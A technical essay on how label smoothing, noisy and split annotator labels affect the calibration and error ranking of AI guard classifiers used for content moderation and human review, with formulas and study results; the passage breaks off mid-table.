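The constant ε/2 matters most when harm is rare. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, both in the training data and in use. Because the formula is linear, it also applies to averages, so the fitted classifier's average harm score is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is about fifty times the true rate.

The ECE would still be only about 5%, lower than the average for any guard model in the audits above, but an operator who uses a low threshold would notice the problem immediately. If missing a harmful message is 50 times as bad as having to review a message, the operator should review every message with more than a 2% chance of harm. The fitted classifier never gives a score below 5%, so the operator would end up reviewing every message.

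The inverse formula corrects the scores in principle, but at low probabilities a small error in the score makes the result badly wrong. A message with a true probability of 0.1% should get a score of 0.0509. If the network gives it 0.0609, the formula returns 1.2%, which is 12 times too high. If the network gives it 0.0409, the formula returns a negative number.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* suggested a variant that avoids the inflated average by spreading ε over the classes in proportion to how common each one is, although the paper's own experiments spread it evenly. With one harmful item in a thousand, the target becomes 0.9001 for a harmful label and 0.0001 for a harmless one, and the average harm score is again 0.1%. However, nearly all the softening falls on "harmful" labels, so the variant does very little to stop the classifier from confidently scoring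 harmful items as harmless. If half the training data are harmful, the variant is identical to even smoothing. Guard models usually train on data with far more harm than real traffic contains, so their scores need a separate correction for prevalence.

### Smoothing over two verdicts or over a whole vocabulary

In a guard model that writes its verdict as a token, smoothing can apply to the two verdicts or to the whole vocabulary, and the choice greatly changes the result. With *K* classes and smoothing of 0.1, the right class has a target of 0.9 + 0.1/*K* and every other class has a target of 0.1/*K*. The ratio between them is 1 + 9*K*, so the loss is lowest when the right class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(1 + 9*K*).

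| Classes | Example | Odds permitted between the right class and one wrong class | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | safe or unsafe | 19 to 1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | small image dataset | 91 to 1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | ImageNet | 9,001 to 1 | 9.1 |
| 128,000 | tokens in a language model | 1,152,001 to 1 | 14.0 |

Most of the probability that smoothing removes from "unsafe" goes to tokens unrelated to safety, and "safe" gets less than one part in a million. Renormalising over the two verdict tokens then discards the probability on all other tokens, so a harm score of 0.9 over the vocabulary becomes 0.999999. A developer who smoothed the two verdicts directly would have to set ε to about 0.0000017 to permit the same odds. Smoothing over the vocabulary would still allow the logit gaps of about 13 that Llama Guard 4's errors imply.

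A developer can avoid this by giving "unsafe" a target of 0.95, "safe" a target of 0.05, and every other token zero. Classifiers with a two-output layer do not have this problem because their only classes are the two verdicts.

Softening only the verdicts also saves memory. Smoothing over a vocabulary requires every token's logit, and Huang and colleagues note that memory-saving versions of cross-entropy often do not support it. They wrote one that does, which cut the memory for computing the loss and its gradients on 8,192 tokens from 28,000 to 1,164 megabytes.

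*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reported that smoothing loses effectiveness as the number of classes grows and when some classes are rare. The paper only loosely supports the two calculations above because its experiments covered image classification and translation, and its main subject was training one model on another's outputs.

### Evidence from image and language models

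Smoothing began as a way to improve accuracy. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* reported that smoothing of 0.1 over 1,000 image classes lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) then showed that it could also improve calibration. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, smoothing of 0.05 cut a network's ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%. Smoothing of 0.1 cut ECE from 7.1% to 3.5% on ImageNet, and from 5.6% to 1.9% for next-word prediction in English-to-German translation.

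The translation model trained with smoothing nevertheless had a higher log loss than the one trained on hard labels at every temperature that Müller and colleagues tried, so its probabilities were less informative overall despite its lower ECE. In image classifiers, smoothing also pulled the training images of each class into tight clusters and erased much of the information about which other classes an image resembled. Losing similar information in a safety classifier could make it harder to pick out doubtful cases for human review.

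The main evidence for fine-tuned language models comes from Huang and colleagues. They trained three models to follow instructions, using three datasets, with and without smoothing of 0.1 over the vocabulary. The table shows each model's ECE in percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, without and with smoothing.

| Model | Alpaca data | Tulu 3 data | OpenHermes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
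| Mistral 7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Accuracy on MMLU changed by about one percentage point at most. ECE also fell on two other multiple-choice tests. Smoothing reduced overconfidence here, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) proposes smoothing as a remedy after finding the same problem in every language tested, even those unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

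The permitted gap of 14 cannot explain these improvements, since a model within that limit can still put more than 99.999% on one answer. Smoothing may act earlier in training, because it pushes down the right token's logit whenever that token's probability exceeds 0.9, and fine-tuning normally ends long before the gaps reach their limit. Part of the improvement could also depend on how one measures confidence. If confidence is the answer's share of the probability over the whole vocabulary, smoothing directly removes up to a tenth of it. A guard model that renormalises over two verdict tokens would not get that benefit.

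Huang and colleagues report that smoothing clearly improved Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters but helped much less at 3 billion and 1 billion. They attribute this to the size of the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. A shorter list limits how far one logit can rise above the rest, and a larger vocabulary leaves more tokens to share the probability. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore cannot easily become overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct.

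Gemma 2 2B does not fit this pattern. It is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it improved the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this result to the model's logit cap, which they say lets small models become overconfident. Their explanation is hard to accept without further tests, because a cap on logits would normally limit confidence.

Their explanation may not apply to harm scores anyway. Suppose one verdict token's logit is 10 above that of every other token in a vocabulary of 128,000. That verdict gets only 15% of the total probability, which doesn't look overconfident. Renormalising over the two verdicts raises its share to 99.995%. A small guard model could therefore be extremely confident in its verdicts even if it spreads probability widely across the whole vocabulary.

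### Noisy labels

Random labelling errors soften a classifier's probabilities in the same way as smoothing. Suppose annotators give the wrong label to 5% of items, whatever the content. A prompt with a true probability of harm *q* then gets the label "harmful" with probability

$$0.95\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.9\,q,$$

which is exactly the formula for smoothing of 0.1. A classifier that fits these labels is already underconfident about the truth. Adding smoothing of 0.1 shrinks its scores again, to 0.095 + 0.81*q*, so a certain case gets about 0.905.

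In practice, a network may memorise the wrong labels instead of averaging over them, and smoothing then makes it repeat those errors less confidently. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), a 2020 paper by Lukasik and colleagues found that smoothing counteracts label noise, whereas *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) found that it softens probabilities too much when noise is high. The two results are compatible if memorisation is the larger problem at low noise and excessive softening is at high noise.

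Noise in the test labels can make smoothing look better than it is. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong at random, a classifier that outputs 0.05 + 0.9*q*, where *q* is the true probability, appears perfectly calibrated, and one that outputs *q* itself appears overconfident. This is a concern for safety benchmarks because two AI models often disagreed with the labels in Hu's check of the Aegis data.

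Calibration can also improve while the classifier gets worse overall. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) tests a method that softens each prediction using the example's neighbours. The researchers trained two image networks on CIFAR-100 with 20% or 40% of the labels corrupted. The method lowered ECE in all four cases, but it improved accuracy and log loss in only one. In the worst case, ECE fell from 16.0% to 9.7% while accuracy dropped from 61.0% to 57.0%.

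### Varying the amount of smoothing

Several recent methods are designed to limit overconfidence without shrinking every probability by the same rule. *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) adjusts the amount of smoothing for each image during training. It compares how strongly the image activates the network's last features with a running average over other images. A small additional network determines whether strong activation leads to more smoothing, to reduce overconfidence, or less, to reduce underconfidence. The amount for any image stays between zero and twice the usual value.

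The table compares ECE in percent for two image networks, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101. Margin-based smoothing, an older method, penalises only logit gaps above a set limit.

| Dataset and network | Hard labels | Fixed smoothing | Adaptive smoothing | Margin-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
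| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.9 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Fixed smoothing improved on hard labels every time, but Bahavan and colleagues found that it did so partly by making many predictions underconfident, as expected from the two-class formula. Adaptive smoothing had a lower ECE than fixed smoothing in four cases and a higher ECE in two.

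Margin-based smoothing can leave most of a two-verdict classifier's probabilities undistorted. The settings Bahavan and colleagues used on CIFAR limit the gap between the two logits to 6, which corresponds to a harm score of 0.9975. A perfectly fitted classifier would then report every true probability between 0.0025 and 0.9975 accurately. A message with a true probability of 0.001 would get a score of 0.0025, compared with 0.051 under ordinary smoothing. But a classifier that memorises its labels could still reach a confidence of 0.9975, so the protection against overfitting is weak. Lowering the limit to 2.94 would cap confidence at 0.95 and leave probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 undistorted, but scores could no longer fall below 0.05, as under ordinary smoothing.

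Label relaxation replaces the single target with a range of acceptable ones. With an allowance of 0.1, any harm score from 0.9 to 1 has no loss under a "harmful" label, so training on that label does not move a score of 0.95. Outside the range, the loss grows with the distance from the nearest edge. Suppose a fraction *q* of similar prompts is labeled harmful and the rest harmless. If the distance is measured by the usual divergence between distributions, the fitted score is 0.1 + 0.8*q*, so relaxation does not remove the floor on harm scores for these prompts.

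Hanselle and colleagues tested smoothing and relaxation on a reward model, a classifier that predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer. They trained it on judgements of helpfulness and tested it on judgements of harmlessness. ECE was 8.1% with ordinary training, 7.3% with relaxation and 6.7% with smoothing. These results are the closest to safety in this group of studies, but the model chose the wrong response 48% to 49% of the time. A model with nearly chance accuracy can lower its ECE just by moving all its probabilities towards 0.5.

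In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) link overconfidence in language models to examples the model could already answer before fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3 8B on these familiar examples, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. On unfamiliar examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. Removing a quarter of the familiar examples improved calibration on one question-answering dataset but worsened it on another.

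The CogCalib method keeps all the examples but adds a penalty such as label smoothing only to the familiar ones. It treats an example as familiar if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, which the method updates during training. Across seven question-answering tasks, CogCalib cut Llama 3 8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues did not test CogCalib on a guard model, where it could have an odd effect. An instruction-tuned model already recognises a blatant request for harm, so its loss on that example is low and CogCalib would soften the target. A borderline request would have a higher loss and keep its hard label. The guard model would then be trained towards less certainty on clear violations and complete certainty on the prompts that annotators are most likely to dispute.

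## Does label smoothing spoil the choice of cases for human review?

Some decisions based on a harm score require an accurate probability, while others only require the texts to be ranked correctly. Label smoothing often improves calibration, but in several experiments it also made a classifier's mistakes harder to identify.

### Decisions that need a true probability

Suppose that blocking a harmless message has a cost of $C_F$ and letting a harmful one through has a cost of $C_M$. If a message is harmful with probability *p*, blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$ and allowing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Blocking is cheaper when

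$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking is 0.2. The operator should then block a message with a 30% chance of harm, because the expected loss is 0.7 from blocking it and 1.2 from allowing it, counting a false alarm as a loss of 1.

The rule goes wrong when the score is not a true probability. Suppose a classifier's logit gaps are three times too wide. It gives this message a harm score of 0.07, so the operator lets it through. The operator also lets through every other message whose true chance of harm is between 20% and 39%. A classifier that perfectly fits labels smoothed by 0.1 instead gives a score of 0.2 to messages whose true chance of harm is 17%, so the operator blocks some messages it would do better to allow.

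Human review adds a third option to allowing or blocking a message. If a review is half as bad as a false alarm and reviewers are always right, review is the best choice for messages with a 12.5% to 50% chance of harm. The operator should allow anything below that range and block anything above it. A queue of the least confident verdicts would centre on 50% instead, which makes sense only if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

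Hu uses the same kind of calculation to choose between models at their usual thresholds. If 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad, OLMo-2-7B is the best of the six general models, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items, because it raises so few false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B is the best, missing 9% of the harmful items.

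### Decisions that need only a ranking

Many operators set their threshold by a false alarm rate instead. They run the classifier on, say, 10,000 harmless prompts and pick the score that only 100 of them exceed. Others send the least confident 10% of verdicts to reviewers. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's logits by one fitted number, doesn't change which prompts are flagged or which verdicts are reviewed, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

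Coverage and risk describe how well a review queue works. Coverage is the share of texts the classifier decides by itself, and risk is its error rate on those texts. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 texts wrong, and its 100 least confident verdicts include 40 of the errors. Sending those 100 texts to a reviewer leaves coverage at 90% and risk at 60/900, or 6.7%. A random queue of the same size would leave risk at about 10%. Plotting risk at every coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it, the AURC, is the average risk over all coverages.

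Hu measured risk for the six general models on the pooled safety benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ECE | Risk with no review | Risk after reviewing 20% | Risk after reviewing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7 | 25.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7 | 32.2 | 29.0 | 24.7 |
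| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 46.4 | 43.3 | 33.2 |

On average, the models were wrong on 26% of all items, but on only 15% of those left after the least confident half was sent for review. They must have been wrong on about 37% of the half sent for review. ECE did not reliably predict how much review helped. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had almost the same ECE, but the error rate on the remaining half was two-thirds lower than the overall rate for Qwen2.5-32B and less than a quarter lower for OLMo-2-7B.

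Among the guard models, WildGuard had the lowest AURC at 6.9%, followed by Aegis at 8.3% and Llama Guard 3 at 9.4%. ShieldGemma's was 17.4%, worse than the general models' average of 14.0%, although its ECE was better than theirs. AURC also depends on accuracy, so ShieldGemma's is high partly because it misses many harmful items.

How an operator fills the review queue also matters. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and simulated a perfect moderator with limited time. They compared sending the moderator the comments scored most toxic with sending those scored closest to 0.5. Sending the comments closest to 0.5 gave better overall results at every queue size they tried, up to 20% of comments. They also found that the Brier score did not reflect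 how well a classifier worked with the moderator, because the queue depends only on how the comments are ranked.

An operator who wants a better queue therefore has to reorder the cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this by training a second model to predict a moderation model's errors from several features of its output, then using those predictions to decide which cases to escalate.

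### Confident errors in image classifiers

Smoothing can change the order too, because it affects what a network learns. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S-16, from scratch on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, varying only the amount of smoothing. They avoided popular training methods that blend images together, because these also soften the labels.

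Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks had to classify every image. But as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon had a higher error rate than those trained on hard labels. More than 1% of even their most confident predictions were wrong, so at a tolerated error rate of 1%, their coverage was close to zero and an operator would have to review nearly every image.

Xia and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that label each pixel of a street scene. In one image, a network trained on hard labels and one trained on smoothed labels both misclassified part of the pavement as road. Those pixels were among the hard-label network's uncertain predictions, but the label-smoothed network assigned them extremely high confidence.

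The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. In another test, the researchers mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photos with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The networks had not trained on the sketches. The researchers accepted only the most confident 10% of predictions, and the table gives the percentage of these that were wrong.

| Smoothing | ResNet-50, photos | ResNet-50, sketches | ViT-S-16, photos | ViT-S-16, sketches |
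|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

The smoothed networks also accepted more sketches. For ResNet-50, the number rose from 1,148 without smoothing to 2,362 with smoothing of 0.3. Accepted errors across photos and sketches rose from 168 to 905 out of 9,088, even though smoothing had lowered the error rate on the full mixture. The comparable danger for a guard model would be that it confidently labels a new style of harmful request "safe", so the request never reaches a reviewer.

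### Why smoothing could disturb the ranking

Xia and colleagues argue that smoothing damages the ranking through cases the network has not fitted well. If a classifier fits smoothed labels perfectly, smoothing should not change the ranking, because the harm score still rises with the true probability of harm.

Their argument compares the gradients of the two losses, which determine how each training step moves the logits. Let *q* now be the true probability that the network's verdict is right, with ε still the amount of smoothing. With *K* classes, smoothing adds

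$$\varepsilon\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

to the gradient on the logit of the predicted class. A positive gradient pushes the logit down, so smoothing holds back a prediction more strongly when it is more likely to be right. Suppose two images have the same confidence, but one prediction has a 95% chance of being right and the other only 30%. With 1,000 classes and smoothing of 0.1, the extra push is 0.095 for the first and 0.030 for the second. The good prediction loses confidence relative to the bad one.

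For a guard model with two verdicts, the quantity to follow is the logit gap in favour of the chosen verdict. Let $\hat{p}$ be the confidence. The pull on the gap is the gradient on the chosen verdict's logit minus the gradient on the other's. With hard labels this is $2(\hat{p} - q)$, and with smoothed labels *q* gives way to the smoothed target, (1 − ε)*q* + ε/2. The extra pull due to smoothing is therefore

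$$2\left[\hat{p} - (1-\varepsilon)q - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right] - 2(\hat{p} - q) = \varepsilon(2q - 1).$$

With smoothing of 0.1, the extra pull towards a narrower gap is 0.098 for a verdict that is right 99% of the time, 0.04 for one that is right 70% of the time, and zero for one that is right half the time. For a verdict that is right only 30% of the time, the pull is −0.04, so smoothing pushes towards a wider gap in favour of a verdict that is probably wrong.

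The size of these pulls depends on the rest of the loss. Take two verdicts with a confidence of 0.9. If the first is right 99% of the time, hard labels widen its gap with a pull of −0.18, and smoothing cuts that by more than half, to −0.082. If the second is right only 30% of the time, hard labels narrow its gap with a pull of 1.2, and smoothing reduces that only slightly, to 1.16. So with two verdicts, smoothing mostly limits how much the gap widens for reliable verdicts and hardly affects the correction of unreliable ones.

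The formula is the same if a developer smooths over a language model's whole vocabulary, because smoothing then subtracts the same ε/*K* from the gradient on each verdict token, and the two terms cancel in the gap. The final limit on the gap is much larger, as the previous section showed, but the imbalance during training is the same.

A second reason to expect trouble among the most confident verdicts is that smoothing brings their ideal logit gaps closer together. For verdicts with a 99% and a 99.9% chance of being right, these gaps differ by 2.3 without smoothing but by only 0.16 with smoothing of 0.1, so a small fitting error of 0.2 could reverse their order. Strict operators care most about this part of the ranking. How much of the order is lost depends on whether smoothing also shrinks the fitting errors.

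In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the same imbalance and propose a different penalty. Smoothing adds a loss term that penalises the labelled class's logit for exceeding the average logit. If the network has chosen the wrong class, this term pushes down the labelled class's logit when it should rise. MaxSup instead penalises the highest logit, whether or not it belongs to the labelled class.

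Unlike some remedies, this one still works when there are only two possible verdicts. The extra pull on the gap becomes ε for every verdict, instead of ε(2*q* − 1). A classifier that fits this loss perfectly has a confidence of *q* − ε/2 or 0.5, whichever is higher. With ε = 0.1, verdicts that are right 99% and 70% of the time get confidences of 0.94 and 0.65. However, the gaps for the most confident verdicts remain about as close together as with smoothing. The ideal gaps for verdicts with a 99% and a 99.9% chance of being right are only 0.17 apart.

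Zhou and colleagues tested MaxSup on images, mainly for accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was 77.7% with MaxSup, 76.9% with smoothing and 76.4% with neither. They did not measure risk at different coverages, so they have not shown that MaxSup repairs the ranking of errors. In a separate experiment with a small transformer, removing only the part of smoothing that acts on wrong predictions raised accuracy from 75.91% to 75.98%, which suggests that this part did little harm.

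### Logit normalisation and its failure with two verdicts

Xia and colleagues recommend a remedy that needs no retraining. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) introduced it as a way to improve the ranking of a finished classifier's errors. For each input, the method subtracts the average logit from all the logits and divides the results by their overall size. The largest of these normalised logits replaces the usual confidence:

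$$s = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar{z}}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \bar{z}|^r\right)^{1/r}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class *k*, $\bar{z}$ is the average logit, and *r* is an exponent that the developer chooses on held-out data. Xia and colleagues tried the whole numbers from 1 to 8 and kept the one with the lowest AURC.

The method works because, when there are many classes, the logits contain information that confidence leaves out. Two images can get the same confidence even if one has a higher top logit, as long as its next few logits are higher too. In the smoothed ResNet-50, wrong predictions had higher top logits than right ones of the same confidence, but in the network trained on hard labels there was hardly any difference. Among predictions with the same confidence, normalisation gives lower scores to those with higher top logits, so it moves the smoothed network's wrong predictions down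 the ranking.

On ImageNet, normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the ones trained on hard labels, and an operator could keep the small gain in accuracy from smoothing. Normalisation made little difference to the networks trained on hard labels. In the street scenes, some confident errors remained after normalisation.

For a guard model with only two logits, the method breaks down. Suppose the logit gap in favour of the verdict is *m*. After subtracting the average, the two logits are *m*/2 and −*m*/2, and the new score is

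$$s = \frac{m/2}{\left[2\,(m/2)^r\right]^{1/r}} = 2^{-1/r}.$$

With *r* = 2, the gap cancels out and every text gets a score of 0.71, whether the verdict was nearly certain or close to 50/50, so the reviewer's queue becomes random.

Leaving out the subtraction keeps the score from being constant but is unlikely to help. The score then depends on the average of the two logits, even when the gap between them is the same. With *r* = 2, logits of 5 and 1 give a score of 0.98, while logits of 9 and 5 give 0.87. Cross-entropy over two verdicts doesn't directly push that average up or down, because its gradients on the two logits always sum to zero, so there is little reason to expect the average to indicate which verdicts are wrong.

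A guard model that writes its verdict as a token also computes logits for the rest of its vocabulary. A developer could normalise over the whole vocabulary, and the score would no longer be constant. It is unclear whether those other logits would help identify moderation errors. In the image experiments, every class was a possible answer, whereas most tokens in a vocabulary have nothing to do with safety.

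### Evidence from text classifiers

Xia and colleagues found in a small experiment that the harm can also appear with text and only two classes. They trained two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One was trained with hard labels and the other with smoothing. The smoothed network had a lower overall error rate but a worse AURC, and it made more errors among its most confident predictions.

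However, the researchers used unusually strong smoothing. They set ε to 0.6, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3 and makes the extra pull six times as strong as with the usual 0.1. They also used 0.6 for two prediction tasks on tables of customer data, again with two classes, and found a similar but weaker effect. They suggest that the networks fitted this simpler data more evenly, and warn that the curves are imprecise because the networks made few errors.

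Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) found no consistent harm from smoothing in a larger study of language models, *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with and without smoothing. For the first two datasets in the table, the task is to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. For the other three, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell shows AURC in percent without and with smoothing.

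| Training data | Similar test data | Data from other sources | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 2.0 → 2.1 | 31.7 → 27.9 | 60.9 → 61.9 |
| MRPC | 6.1 → 6.1 | 40.5 → 39.1 | 63.9 → 65.0 |
| SNLI | 2.8 → 2.7 | 23.3 → 22.4 | 32.4 → 31.7 |
| MNLI | 5.5 → 5.2 | 16.5 → 16.9 | 28.4 → 28.6 |
| DNLI | 7.4 → 5.1 | 53.6 → 53.0 | 51.9 → 53.7 |

Smoothing lowered AURC in four of five cases on similar data and four of five on data from other sources, the opposite of its effect with the sketches. On adversarial data, it raised AURC in four of five cases, but never by more than two points.

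These results do not rule out the problem that Xia and colleagues found. AURC averages over all coverages and falls when accuracy improves, so it can fall even if the most confident verdicts contain more errors. Varshney and colleagues also do not state how much smoothing they used. Still, their models resemble guard models more than image networks trained from scratch do. A pretrained language model that needs only light fine-tuning may fit its data evenly enough for the imbalance to matter less.

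In content moderation, the closest evidence concerns focal loss rather than label smoothing. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence. Kivlichan and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers with focal loss and with ordinary cross-entropy, then measured how well uncertainty picked out errors, using the area under a precision-recall curve (higher is better). For a standard BERT classifier, focal loss lowered this measure from 0.405 to 0.380 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.358 to 0.302 on comments from news sites.

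Part of that drop is expected because the classifier also made fewer mistakes. Its error rate fell from 7.7% to 5.2% on the first set and from 3.7% to 2.1% on the second, and rarer errors are harder to find by this measure. The classifiers trained with focal loss also tended to do better after the simulated moderator had reviewed the queue. A somewhat worse choice of cases can therefore be acceptable if the classifier makes fewer errors.

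None of these studies trained the same guard model with and without smoothing and compared which errors reached the reviewer, so the effect on guard models remains untested. Such a test would need a lot of data, because smoothing harmed image classifiers most among their most confident predictions, where errors are rare. If a guard model decides 1,000 texts without review at a 1% error rate, we would expect only ten errors, and chance alone could easily make that six or fourteen.

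## What does a classifier learn from disagreement among annotators?

Label smoothing adds the same amount of doubt to every training label. Annotators' votes are more split on some messages than others, so a classifier trained on them could learn which messages people disagree about. However, votes are expensive to collect, and a split vote can mean either that people see a message differently or that some annotators made a mistake.

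### From votes to a training target

Suppose five annotators judge a prompt and three of them call it harmful. The usual soft label is the share of votes, 0.6 for harmful and 0.4 for harmless. If the classifier's harm score is *p*, its cross-entropy on this target is

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p).$$

A developer could instead put the prompt in the training data five times, once with each annotator's own label. The average loss over the five copies is

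$$\frac{3(-\ln p) + 2(-\ln(1-p))}{5},$$

which is the same expression, with its minimum at *p* = 0.6. The soft label is therefore just a compact way of keeping all five labels. Majority voting replaces them with a single "harmful", the same target as for a unanimous vote.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose 80% of all possible raters would call a comment harmful, and a developer picks five of them at random. The chance that at least three say "harmful" is

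$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.942.$$

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated to such majority labels gives these comments a score of 0.94. An operator who reads the score as the share of people who would object will think 6% disagree, when 20% do.

| Share of all raters who would say "harmful" | Chance that a majority of three does | Chance that a majority of five does |
|---|---|---|
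| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

When fewer than 50% of people would find a comment harmful, the majority label instead understates how many object. To review every comment that at least a quarter of people would find harmful, the operator would need a threshold of about 0.10. Hiring more raters makes the distortion worse. With 25 raters, the majority would call the first comment harmful more than 99.9% of the time.

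Vote shares become more precise with more raters. The standard error of a share *q* estimated from *n* votes is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. For the comment that 80% of raters would call harmful, this is 18 percentage points with five votes, 9 with 20 and 4 with 100. Five raters would be unanimous about this comment a third of the time, producing a hard label, and most of them would call it harmless 6% of the time.

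These errors matter less in training than their size suggests. Over many similar comments the targets average 0.8, so a score of 0.8 still minimises the loss. But a network that memorises its training data will learn each panel's random errors. The errors also add noise to the test results. A classifier that gives exactly 0.8 to every such comment still has an average squared difference of 0.032 from the five-vote shares.

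### Two meanings of a harm score

A score of 0.8 can mean that a message has an 80% chance of breaking a policy, or that 80% of people would object to it. The two meanings require different instructions to annotators. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a written policy, and the developer wants them all to reach the same answer. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.

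Guard models mostly enforce written policies. Suppose a policy bans instructions for making weapons, and two of five raters overlook the line that breaks it in a long reply. A target of 0.6 would train the classifier to give a clear violation a score of only 0.6. Majority voting is useful in this case. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. The same calculation earlier showed how majority voting overstates agreement, but here the higher figure is a gain in accuracy.

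Soft labels can still make sense under a written policy, but they should give the probability of a violation rather than the share of "harmful" votes. If raters are right 80% of the time, each "harmful" vote multiplies the odds of a violation by four and each "safe" vote divides them by four. The probability also depends on how common violations are.

| "Harmful" votes out of five | Vote share | Chance of a violation if half of all items are violations | Chance if one in ten is |
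|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Real raters don't err independently, because the same misleading phrase can fool several of them, so the true probabilities are less extreme than these.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) defend the descriptive view, arguing that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of a hidden true label. They recommend collecting several votes per item by default for safety and toxicity as well as for politeness. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also want toxicity scores to reflect how much people agree.

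The share of people who call a comment toxic means little unless the developer specifies which people. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Labels can also vary widely within a small, trained group. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave five trained annotators the same 1,000 tweets with only a one-sentence definition of toxicity. One annotator labelled 12 tweets toxic, while another labelled 103.

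Many policies produce both kinds of disagreement, since a rule against "harassment" leaves room for opinion even when raters read carefully. A developer can partly separate the two by sending split items back to the raters with the relevant policy clause. If the raters then agree, the split probably came from a mistake, and if they still disagree, the policy doesn't settle the case.

### Calibration against a majority label

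When annotators disagree, ECE can penalise a classifier for predicting their votes correctly. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an oracle that outputs the true share of votes for each answer. The oracle always picks the majority answer, so its accuracy against the majority label is 100%. Its confidence is the share of votes for that answer, which is below 100% whenever anyone dissents. ECE treats the difference as underconfidence.

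They tested the oracle on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model they had fine-tuned on the same task.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
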